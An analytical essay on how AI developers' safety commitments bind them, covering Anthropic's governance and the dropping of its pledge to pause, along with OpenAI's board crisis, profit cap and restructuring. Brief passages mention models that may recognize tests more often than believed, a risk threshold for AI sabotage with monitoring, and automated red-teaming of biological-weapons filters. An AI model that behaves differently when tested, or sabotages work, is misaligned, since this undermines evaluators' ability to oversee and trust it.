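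The seven founders together own roughly a tenth of the company, so other investors bore most of any profit lost through those decisions. This estimate uses Lichtenberg's figures, which are that each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares and that 846.8 million shares are about 5 percent of the company. The decisions are some evidence of what the present leaders prefer, but they don't commit anyone, because management could reverse either one without asking shareholders.

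Each founder has also pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares, which would cost them far more. At $74 a share, the middle of the price range in the November amendment, a founder's 240 million shares are worth about $17.8 billion. If breaking a safety pledge raised the share price by 10 percent, a founder would gain about $1.8 billion before the donation and about $355 million after it. The donation would reduce the financial temptation but not remove it. It would also make future safety spending a weaker signal, because the founders would then bear about 2 percent of the cost instead of 10.

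Founders can give away their wealth and still keep control. According to Lichtenberg, they can part with 98 percent of their shares and still have a say over the Class F vote. Rijo (2026) adds in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that two charities have irrevocably given Dario Amodei the right to vote their shares.

### What the Trust can do, and who can overrule it

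Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company explained that it wanted directors to balance profit against the public benefit when its decisions would have consequences far beyond the company. Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation, a legal form that allows directors to weigh the public interest. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) presents the Trust as an addition to that form, intended to commit the company to safety while still letting investors profit.

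The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, so a higher share price gives them no reason to excuse a broken pledge. Their power is mostly indirect. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that, according to Anthropic's filing, they have no authority over strategy or daily management. They choose directors, who supervise the executives who decide what to build and release. However, *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), an article in the Swiss business magazine Bilanz, says the Trust can stop company decisions.

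In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic must notify the Trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The trustees could then try to block the action through their directors.

The Trust's directors hold a board majority only when all four of the Trust's seats are filled. In early October 2026, one was vacant, which left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, so the Trust's directors could not outvote management on an ordinary question while the vacancy lasted.

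The Trust's majority is also fairly recent. According to an update in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critical post from 2024, the Trust elected one of five directors at the time and was due to elect three by that November. Anthropic's executives picked the first trustees, but trustees now serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, so executives have less direct influence over who joins.

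The critics worried mainly that investors could overrule or abolish the Trust. Fortune (2026) describes a paper that presents this power as an advantage of Anthropic's structure over OpenAI's, since a supermajority of investors can end the arrangement if it fails. The same power makes the Trust a less dependable guarantee for outsiders, because the investors who would lose most from an expensive pause could remove the body meant to insist on it. As loops points out, the charter contains no such override, so the details had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic kept private until it filed it with its registration statement.

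Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the new documents for Anthropic's stock-market listing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. If that is right, the employees can decide a dispute between the founders and the trustees by choosing a side. An outsider who wants to know whether Anthropic would keep a pledge then needs to judge all three groups, including a workforce that grows and changes with every round of hiring.

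Mowshowitz also argues that the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not for AI safety. The trustees' backgrounds somewhat support this. Lichtenberg lists the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist, with a fifth seat empty. They may be hard to intimidate and have reputations to protect, but they would depend on others to tell them whether a model was dangerous.

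### What happens as the founders leave

A founder loses a place in the Founder LLC by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for cause. The remaining founders direct the whole 50.1 percent by majority vote. If they cannot form a majority, the Class F votes follow the Class A votes.

| Founders remaining | Founders needed to direct 50.1% of the general vote |
|---|---|
| **7** | 4 |
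| **5** | 3 |
| **3** | 2 |
| **2 or fewer** | The special share lapses after 90 days |

Each departure therefore concentrates power until the arrangement ends. The number of people who must agree could fall from four today to two, and those two could be the Amodeis. An outsider who trusts the seven as a group should consider which of them would remain.

If each founder had a 10 percent chance of leaving in any year, independently of the others, fewer than three would remain after ten to eleven years on average. The founders may well stay longer, since all seven were still at the company more than five years after leaving OpenAI together. But a serious quarrel could drive several out at once. The Reuters account of the September draft also refers to co-founders "or their successors", so the period could last longer if departing founders can pass on their places.

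The Trust's share has no expiry date. Once the founders' share lapses, the Trust will still elect most of the board, and the remaining shareholders will elect the rest. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic from then on. Control will then pass from seven people with a long public record to trustees whom today's trustees, or their successors, have yet to choose. A sacrifice the founders make in 2026 reveals very little about those future trustees.

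The arrangement does limit one kind of type shift, because a buyer who wanted to exploit Anthropic's reputation could not take control by buying Class A shares. This protection depends on the founders, however, who could change their minds or agree to a sale. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reports that Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve the founders' share. Investors evidently preferred a company under the founders' control to the alternatives on offer, which may reflect confidence in the founders' commercial judgment as much as in their caution.

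Outsiders will also have trouble noticing gradual changes. Anthropic plans to publish a public benefit report every year, and the *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with comments by the Trust. If the trustees used that space to criticize management, outsiders would learn more than they would from praise, because the trustees could expect criticism to strain their relations with management. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (2026), the business school dean Bhaskar Chakravorti objects that the company's public-benefit disclosures describe its efforts but not their results.

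### OpenAI's five days in November 2023

A crisis shows whether people will obey those who have the authority to decide under a company's charter. In November 2023, a six-member nonprofit board controlled OpenAI and its for-profit subsidiary. Three members were company leaders: chief executive Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, came from outside the company.

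On Friday, November 17, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman, announcing that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Brockman resigned the same day. By Monday, Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor and supplier of computing power, had offered jobs to both men and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman's return. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo stayed on the board.

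The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, and nobody overturned their decision in court. They gave way because the staff could take their skills elsewhere. According to the employees' letter, the board had told the company's leaders that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". That threat might have worked if the researchers had been likely to scatter. But Microsoft's offer meant they could have continued their work together at a company whose directors had no duty to put safety first, so the board could have destroyed OpenAI without slowing the research it was supposed to supervise.

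OpenAI had presented its nonprofit board as a safeguard, so outsiders could reasonably have studied the directors' dispositions to predict what the company would do. The outcome showed that the dispositions of Altman, the staff and Microsoft mattered more on this question. OpenAI has since reorganized, but the same imbalance would arise at any developer whose staff can move as a group to a well-funded rival, regardless of the details of its charter.

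The staff's motives are harder to determine. Many were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, so Altman's dismissal threatened their savings. They may also have admired Altman, felt pressure from colleagues or objected to a decision that the directors hardly explained. Signing a letter that almost everyone else is signing carries little risk, so the number of signatures is weaker evidence of each person's convictions than it seems.

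The crisis was also not a clear test of a safety pledge. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, the review found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust between the board and Altman, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Safety had some part in the quarrel. Toner had co-written *Decoding Intentions*, the CSET paper that treated Anthropic's delay of Claude as a costly signal, and *The New York Times* reported that Altman had reproached her for criticizing OpenAI in it. But nobody had to decide that week whether to halt a dangerous model. If the directors had dismissed Altman for breaking a specific public promise, and had published the evidence, the staff might have been divided.

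A similar conflict at Anthropic would follow different rules. If the Trust's directors dismissed Dario Amodei, the founders' 50.1 percent would not be enough to replace those directors, but on Mowshowitz's reading the founders could overrule the Trust with the employees' support. OpenAI's staff had to threaten to leave, whereas Anthropic's employees would have a vote. Rijo reports that they lose their voting shares if they join a competitor, which gives them a reason to stay and settle the dispute inside the company, though not to side with the Trust. Employees who own ordinary shares would also have their own money at stake in any decision to pause.

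## Case record: Anthropic's pledge to pause, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic is a useful test of whether an early sacrifice predicts later conduct, because the same founders have led it throughout. It held back its first product in 2022, pledged in 2023 to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, and dropped that pledge in February 2026.

### The delayed release of Claude

Anthropic trained a first version of its chatbot Claude in 2022 but did not release it until March 2023, more than three months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner took the delay as a costly signal that Anthropic would not join the rush ChatGPT had started.

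Outsiders cannot tell how much the delay cost, because the evidence that Claude was ready to sell and that Anthropic held it back out of caution comes from Anthropic itself. Amodei (2026) makes a similar but broader claim in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that the company has "at many points" given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission.

Whatever the amount, it was a sunk cost long before any pause could come due.

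Anthropic also ended the delay once a rival had released a similar product. Outsiders therefore learned that it was willing to let a rival release first, but not whether it would let rivals get far ahead, which a pause might require.

### The pledge and its exceptions

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first framework of its kind from an AI company. The policy matched levels of dangerous capability with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. If a model could help people make biological weapons, for instance, Anthropic would need stronger protection against misuse and theft of the model.

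*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organization GovAI, explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before reaching the next level. People still disagree about how firm the commitment was. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 of the policy, calls it an implied commitment, while others think it was stronger than Anthropic now suggests.

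The first version had a narrow escape clause that would not have covered ordinary competition. Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help prevent it.

In October 2024 Anthropic widened the clause. The company could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. If it did so, it would also press the US government to regulate. From then on, one careless rival was enough to release Anthropic from its pledge, and a company in a race should expect to have such a rival.

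The table combines Williams and Freund's account of the escape clause with the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| **1.0** | September 19, 2023 | Pause commitment, with an exception for extreme emergencies |
| **2.0** | October 15, 2024 | Wider exception; general arguments about a model's abilities replace tests fixed in advance |
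| **2.1** | March 31, 2025 | New weapons threshold; Anthropic drops its promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| **2.2** | May 14, 2025 | The ASL-3 security standard no longer covers theft by sophisticated insiders |
| **3.0** | February 24, 2026 | No pause commitment; separate lists of company plans and industry recommendations |
| **3.1** | April 2, 2026 | Anthropic states that it may still choose to pause |
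| **3.2** | April 29, 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
| **3.3** | May 26, 2026 | New definition of the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| **3.4** | July 8, 2026 | Stricter definition of the threshold for automated research; fewer employees see unredacted risk reports |

Some of the early changes followed lapses. Anthropic (2026) lists several that it found when it reviewed its first year under the policy. Its latest evaluations were three days late, and in one field they did not establish the sixfold safety margin the policy called for. The lapses were minor and Anthropic reported them itself, but it relaxed both rules in version 2.0, doubling the interval between evaluations to six months and dropping the sixfold margin.

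The pledge did influence Anthropic while the company could afford to keep it. To meet the ASL-3 standard, which it activated in May 2025, Anthropic built filters that block dangerous requests and answers about chemical and biological weapons. It reports that it could do this at a reasonable cost.

### What version 3.0 left in place

Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks every leading developer should do.

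| When AI can... | Anthropic alone will... | Anthropic recommends that every leading developer... |
|---|---|---|
| **Help people with basic training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons** | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams are not much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| **Replace the rare experts needed to make new ones** | Extend those protections to more uses and advise policymakers | Make the same argument about well-funded teams |
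| **Commit sabotage in a setting that relies heavily on it** | Report on its models' abilities, its monitoring and the risk | Make a strong argument that its AI will not do so |
| **Automate or dramatically speed up AI research** | Pursue security research, log and analyze its AI development, test its models' behavior and publish the findings | Make a strong argument that neither governments, insiders nor the AI itself will cause a catastrophe |

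The middle column contains mostly work that Anthropic was already doing or expected to manage. The right column contains the expensive items, including security strong enough to stop governments from stealing a model, which the old policy had required at higher levels.

Anthropic must still delay its work in two situations, both involving AI that can automate or dramatically speed up research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it must match their level of safety.

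Neither rule applies in a close race against a careless rival, when a pause would hurt Anthropic most. The second rule resembles the conditional pledge that Han and colleagues modeled, except that nobody punishes a breach. Elsewhere, Anthropic now says it "would strongly consider pausing", a promise it could keep without ever pausing.

The new policy also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that Anthropic calls ambitious but not hard commitments. The company promises to avoid lowering a goal just because it cannot meet it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records one success. By October 2026 the company had built an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters, almost three months before the deadline. The goal required the system to do at least as well as all the participants in the company's public bug bounty combined. Anthropic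 sets these goals and judges its own progress, but outsiders can at least compare a dated goal with the result.

Risk Reports, which Anthropic promises every three to six months, are probably the more valuable addition. Anthropic must use them to explain why it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks, and to acknowledge significant risks even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. If its case for going ahead relies heavily on the comparison with rivals, the board and the Trust must approve the report.

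The reports also give outside experts claims to dispute. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August includes a warning that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. The nonprofit evaluator METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact confidential information from the review, though METR was free to disclose that Anthropic had done so.

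### The arguments over dropping the pledge

Anthropic (2026) explained that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was inconclusive, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. Anthropic had hoped to use its thresholds to persuade governments and rivals to act, but this evidence gave it only a weak case.

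Anthropic's other reasons were that governments had turned toward competitiveness and growth, and that no single company could put the strongest safeguards in place. The research organization RAND had described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

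Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) also argues that if one developer pauses while the others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do leading safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it dropped the pledge because of consequences it expected but had not yet faced.

Karnofsky published a longer defense, in which he acknowledged that giving up the implied commitment to pause was the biggest change. He stressed how much work the ASL-3 protections had taken and maintained that RAND's highest level of security was not yet possible. He also saw little prospect of sufficient regulation.

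Anthropic also argued that the old policy discouraged honesty, because declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. On February 10, 2026, it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of a junior researcher, which was the threshold then in force, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. Two weeks later it abolished that threshold. The timing fits Anthropic's argument about incentives, but also the suspicion that it was avoiding an obligation that would soon apply. In its defense, Anthropic published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway.

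Williams and Freund at first viewed the new policy rather negatively, mainly because it makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They had also valued the pledge as a future signal, since an actual pause would have shown the world that Anthropic took the danger seriously. They became more positive after considering the alternatives:

- Anthropic could have kept the pledge and paused, but it would have fallen behind.
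- It could have kept the pledge and used the escape clause, but it would then have been tempted to play down the risk its own models added.
- It could drop the pledge, explain why and publish more information, which they considered the best of the three.

They had already thought an actual pause unlikely, so they felt they were losing less than other people did.

Another option was to replace the pledge with a smaller one that Anthropic could keep in a race. Williams and Freund suggest minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals, or required board approval before it releases very capable models. They also argue that if competition is the problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

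Some critics complained that Anthropic had let people believe its pledge was binding when the escape clause made it conditional, and Williams and Freund agree that the company failed to correct that impression. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, accused Anthropic of dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used for marketing. Khlaaf also thinks Anthropic's policies always paid too little attention to the harm existing products cause.

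Anthropic changed the policy openly, through its own procedures, and before the pledge required a pause, so in a narrow sense it didn't break its word. But anyone who had relied on the pledge was left without it, just as they would have been after a breach.

### When the threshold arrived

Less than nine months later, Anthropic was in roughly the situation it had made the pledge for. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a stock-market filing of November 10 in which the company determined that it had met its threshold for automated research. It based this on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models". A day earlier it had stated, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold.

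Anthropic had made this threshold harder to reach in July. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), AI had to be improving twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI in the research. Under version 3.4, AI also had to be improving at twice the fastest pace the company had actually seen over at least three generations of models without such help.

Anthropic's 2025 policy required stronger safeguards at a similar threshold, and a pause if Anthropic could not provide them, unless it invoked the escape clause. Under the new policy, it only had to pursue the research, monitoring and testing in its own plan. The declaration gives some support to the argument about honesty, since Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold once the announcement no longer risked a compulsory pause. But AI had also improved a great deal in the meantime, so Anthropic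 might have had to admit meeting the threshold under either policy.

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had voluntarily delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The delay was meant to improve security and alignment (how reliably the model behaves as intended), and Amodei denied that any security incident had prompted it. He argues in his essay that six weeks is substantial when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

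Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the state of the art before using it to help improve future models. It calls this an experiment. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who thinks developers should stop altogether, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate (*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, 2026).

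Anthropic set a precedent by limiting access to Mythos Preview. *The Deferral Trap* recounts that on April 7 Anthropic gave access only to selected technology companies, so they could strengthen their defenses. About nine weeks later, Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a model of the same class (Fortune, 2026).

Anthropic chose when to begin each of these delays and could end them whenever it liked. The delays are evidence that it will give up some of its lead for safety, but not that it would let rivals overtake it. The evidence for the six-week delay also depends on Amodei's word, because outsiders don't know when training would otherwise have started.

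### Reputation was the only bond

CSET lists public commitments to test AI models as an example of tied hands, a type of costly signal. Anthropic's pledge to pause was of the same type, but the company had placed no money in escrow, and its voluntary framework did not name a penalty or anyone who could collect one.

Anthropic could also release itself from the pledge without an outsider's consent. Under version 3.0, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The company must publish the new text by the day it takes effect.

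That left audience costs. Williams and Freund expected a release without adequate safeguards to draw public scrutiny and perhaps government intervention. Recruits were another audience. Amodei reports that many people joined Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, and that rivals became more interested in a practice after a few candidates cited it. Employees who cared about the pledge could have resigned if Anthropic broke it.

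An audience reacts most strongly to a clear breach, and Anthropic avoided one by changing the policy before the pledge required a pause. Even if the company had refused to pause, the escape clause would have made the breach less clear, because Anthropic could have pointed to a careless rival.

### Did its values change, or the price?

A change in leadership is an unlikely explanation, because all seven founders were still at Anthropic. Their priorities could have shifted as the company grew, but most of the evidence suggests that the reason was how much Anthropic stood to lose by pausing.

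Anthropic acted like a developer under competitive pressure, keeping its easier precautions and giving up the promises that might have made it fall behind its competitors. It kept its existing protections, added reports that can embarrass it, and, according to Fortune (2026), moved about 150 product engineers to security work from April 2026. It still promises to delay when it has a clear lead or its competitors are equally careful, which is when delaying would hurt its competitive position least.

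A long pause would have cost Anthropic more in 2026 than in 2023. Investors valued the company at a few billion dollars in 2023 and at $965 billion in June 2026. If a pause had cost it a tenth of its value, it would have lost a few hundred million dollars in 2023 and $96.5 billion in June 2026.

A third possibility is that Anthropic dropped the pledge because of what its leaders believe about pausing. Amodei considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then develop powerful AI first. Someone who thinks a lone pause would make the world more dangerous can drop the pledge and still care about safety as much as before. However, this belief is also very convenient for a company that wants to keep selling AI, and outsiders can't tell how much that influenced it.

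Anthropic's conduct would be more revealing if its rivals accepted strong safety measures and Anthropic still refused to match them or delay its own models. But the wording lets Anthropic avoid this test, because the company itself decides whether the evidence about its competitors is strong enough.

Mowshowitz (2026) also reaches a mixed verdict in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judging that the company has done some admirable things at substantial cost and others that are deeply disappointing.

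### What outsiders could have known in 2023

Nobody could have predicted from the 2022 Claude delay how Anthropic would treat a promise that might cost it tens of billions. At least two types of company would have waited: one that would pause whatever its rivals did, and one that would hold back only while it wasn't falling behind. The delay therefore couldn't distinguish between them, however much it cost. Anthropic's later conduct looks much more like the second type.

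The policy's text was a better guide to the strength of the pledge. Readers in 2023 could see that it set no penalty and left the higher safety levels largely undefined. However, the escape clause covered only extreme emergencies, so readers had no particular reason to expect ordinary competition to end the pledge.

In October 2024, sixteen months before it dropped the pledge, Anthropic changed a footnote so that it could lower its safeguards in response to a careless rival. This was the clearest warning that the pledge might not last, because the pause was no longer unconditional.

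People had already disputed whether Anthropic kept its word. A summary in *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses the company's leaders of giving early investors and employees the impression that it would release only "second-best" models. Anthropic later released models that it described as among the most advanced, beginning with Claude 3 Opus. The evidence for the supposed promise is largely people's recollections of conversations, so it is weaker than the record of the written pledge. Still, the dispute was a reason to ask Anthropic for precise commitments in writing.

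### What dropping the pledge cost

Anthropic paid no fine and forfeited no deposit, but it lost some people's trust. Williams and Freund think its chance of winning them back depends on how it carries out the new policy. Any financial effect is hard to see. Four months later the company was worth $965 billion, and in November investors bought its shares in a record sale. It might have been worth slightly more with the pledge in place, or less if investors had feared a pause.

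Investors don't seem to have objected to restraint either. Parekh, citing Reuters, reports that the shares rose about 8 percent in early trading after Amodei announced the training delay and the waiting period, though other news may have contributed. If a company can raise its share price by announcing a short delay, a careless developer has a reason to announce one too, and outsiders should give less weight to the announcement than to the lead the company gives up.

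Anthropic's decision may harm other people more than it harms the company. Eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks, many modeled on Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund fear that some will use the decision as an excuse to weaken their own promises without publishing more in return.

Anthropic's own future promises are also less credible. Outsiders who trusted the pledge to pause now have a documented case of the company withdrawing a promise because it expected the promise to become too burdensome. The 14-day wait has the same weakness as that pledge, since Anthropic can end it at will and would lose only its reputation.

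## Case record: OpenAI's profit cap and nonprofit control

Anthropic could drop its pledge to pause because only its reputation was at stake. OpenAI wrote its early commitments into its legal structure and its contracts with investors, which were supposed to bind whoever later ran or financed the company. It has since abolished its cap on investors' profits. Its nonprofit remains in control only because two state officials objected to a plan to end that control.

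### Three early commitments

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In 2019, when OpenAI needed billions of dollars for computing power, it set up a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit board's control.

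| | What it revealed | How it changed later incentives | Who could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nonprofit control (2015)** | The founders were willing to start an organization that nobody could own | Directors with little to gain from breaking a pledge would make the decisions | The directors, unless a state attorney general objected |
| **Promise to assist a safer rival (2018)** | Little, because it cost nothing to make | Hardly at all, because OpenAI set no penalty for breaking it | OpenAI's leaders |
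| **Profit cap (2019)** | Some willingness to give up very large returns | Investors would gain nothing from profits above the cap | OpenAI and its investors, with the nonprofit's consent |

When OpenAI (2019) announced the subsidiary, it said that only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in it, and that only directors without a stake could vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. These rules reduced the directors' temptation to put profit first, but did not help them in November 2023, when staff and Microsoft forced them to take Sam Altman back.

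In its Charter, OpenAI promises to drop out of the race and help a rival that is close to building AGI first, provided the rival shares its values and takes safety seriously. A typical trigger would be that the rival has "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

OpenAI could lose most of its business by keeping this promise, but OpenAI also judges whether a rival is careful enough and close enough for the promise to apply. Leaders who wanted to carry on could call the rival reckless or claim that OpenAI was ahead. Investors and employees signed agreements that the Charter came first, even at the expense of their own stakes. Those agreements made it harder for them to object if OpenAI kept the promise, but gave neither the rival nor the public a way to enforce it.

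The promise was still on OpenAI's website in September 2026, but it is not among the principles Altman published that April in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). Altman expects only that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with other developers to solve serious safety problems before going further, and adds that the principles may change.

### How the cap worked

Suppose an investor put in an amount I with a cap of m times that amount, and the investment would have returned R without a cap. The investor received the smaller of R and m × I, and the nonprofit received anything left over:

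- investor's return = min(R, m × I);
- nonprofit's share = max(0, R − m × I).

OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. Chicago Booth's *Profit or Purpose* gives the example of a $10 million investment, on which the cap would be $1 billion.

| Return without a cap | Investor receives | Nonprofit receives |
|---|---|---|
| $400 million | $400 million | Nothing |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | Nothing |
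| $5 billion | $1 billion | $4 billion |

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* explains that the cap was meant to remove the incentive to pursue unlimited profit at the risk of releasing something catastrophically dangerous. Suppose this investor's stake will be worth $1 billion if OpenAI holds back a risky model. Releasing the model has an even chance of raising the stake to $5 billion and an even chance of destroying the company. Without a cap, a release is worth $2.5 billion to the investor on average, so the investor wants one. Capping the investor's return at $1 billion lowers that average to $500 million, so the investor would rather wait.

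The cap reduces the temptation to break a pledge only once the company has become extremely valuable. While the company is small, if an investor's stake will be worth $200 million without a release and has an even chance of reaching $1 billion with one, the investor favors the release with or without a cap. The cap also doesn't penalize anyone for breaking a pledge.

The cap was an ambiguous signal. Founders who thought the best plausible result was a twentyfold return would give up nothing by offering a hundredfold cap. OpenAI claimed to expect returns far above the cap if it succeeded, and on that view the cap was a real sacrifice, though investors and employees would bear most of it.

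The 100x cap applied only to the first round. OpenAI negotiated the cap separately with each later investor, and Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft was not among the first-round investors. According to *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, a forum post, Altman described the cap in 2021 as "single digits now". The later terms were stricter because a lower cap takes effect sooner.

The same post cites press reports that the cap would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025, which OpenAI had not acknowledged. Four increases would raise a cap of 100 to about 207. The risky release in the example would then be worth $1.04 billion on average, slightly more than waiting, so the investor would favor it again.

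### Investors ask for new terms

The company and its investors could both gain by lifting the cap, a weakness that renegotiation theorists identified in contracts of this kind. The nonprofit stood to lose, so its directors had to agree or accept something in exchange.

Investors also had a strong bargaining position because those in two recent funding rounds had reportedly obtained the right to reclaim $26.6 billion if OpenAI did not end the nonprofit's control by certain deadlines. Keeping that safeguard could therefore have required OpenAI to return the money.

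In 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. OpenAI needed to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based. Both officials supervise charities, and Delaware's also legally represents a charity's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity".

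Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review that October. After she and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, intervened, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that it would keep the nonprofit in control but remove the profit caps. Altman argued that the caps had made sense when one developer seemed likely to dominate, but not when there were many strong competitors.

That argument is only partly convincing. If competition had made enormous profits unlikely, investors would have lost little to high caps and had little reason to want them removed. Later investors with single-digit caps had more reason, because they could have reached their caps with an ordinary success.

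OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation, like Anthropic, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) puts the Foundation's stake at about 26 percent, then worth $130 billion.

The nonprofit thus exchanged everything above the caps for about a quarter of the whole. Suppose the caps had let investors and employees take a total of $1 trillion before the nonprofit received anything, a hypothetical figure because outsiders don't know the real one.

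| Total value of the company | Nonprofit's share under the caps | Nonprofit's share with a 26 percent stake |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

Whatever the real total was, the nonprofit does better under the new arrangement in more ordinary outcomes, where the company is worth less than about 1.35 times that total. It does worse above that value, in the extreme outcomes for which OpenAI had designed the cap.

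The exchange also changed what the nonprofit has at stake. By September 2026 its shares were worth close to $200 billion, so a safety delay that cut the company's value by a tenth would cost the nonprofit about $20 billion. Under the old structure, it would have lost nothing as long as the company's value stayed below the caps.

### What the attorneys general obtained

Bonta's conditions are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed on October 27. Delaware announced largely similar terms the next day. The nonprofit holds Class N shares, which give it the sole power to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them. On safety and security questions, those directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

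The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, Zico Kolter, can attend the company's board meetings but cannot serve as a company director.

The table's middle column lists duties whose breach an official could establish fairly easily, and the right column lists decisions that the conditions leave to directors.

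| Subject | What an official can check and take to court | What directors decide |
|---|---|---|
| **Control** | The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control or mission, or to weaker Class N rights | Whether to give up the Class N shares, and whether to remove a company director |
| **Releases** | The committee must remain part of the nonprofit, with a contract giving it approval rights | Whether to delay or halt a model |
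| **Board members** | Within a year, one director besides Kolter must serve only on the nonprofit's board | Whom to appoint, and which company directors count as independent |
| **Resources** | The company must provide staff and technology to the nonprofit for free | How much the nonprofit reasonably needs |
| **Information** | The company must report publicly every year, and its senior staff must be available to meet California officials every quarter | How to describe progress toward the mission |

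The rule that directors must consider only the mission is legally binding but hard to enforce. Suppose the directors approve a risky release and record their belief that wider access to AI benefits humanity. To prove a breach, an official would have to show that the directors were really thinking about the share price.

California's memorandum sets no fine. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone. The 21-day period gives the attorney general time to examine a change but no power to veto it. If outside experts are needed, the nonprofit pays for them. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* notes that both attorneys general reserved the right to go to court.

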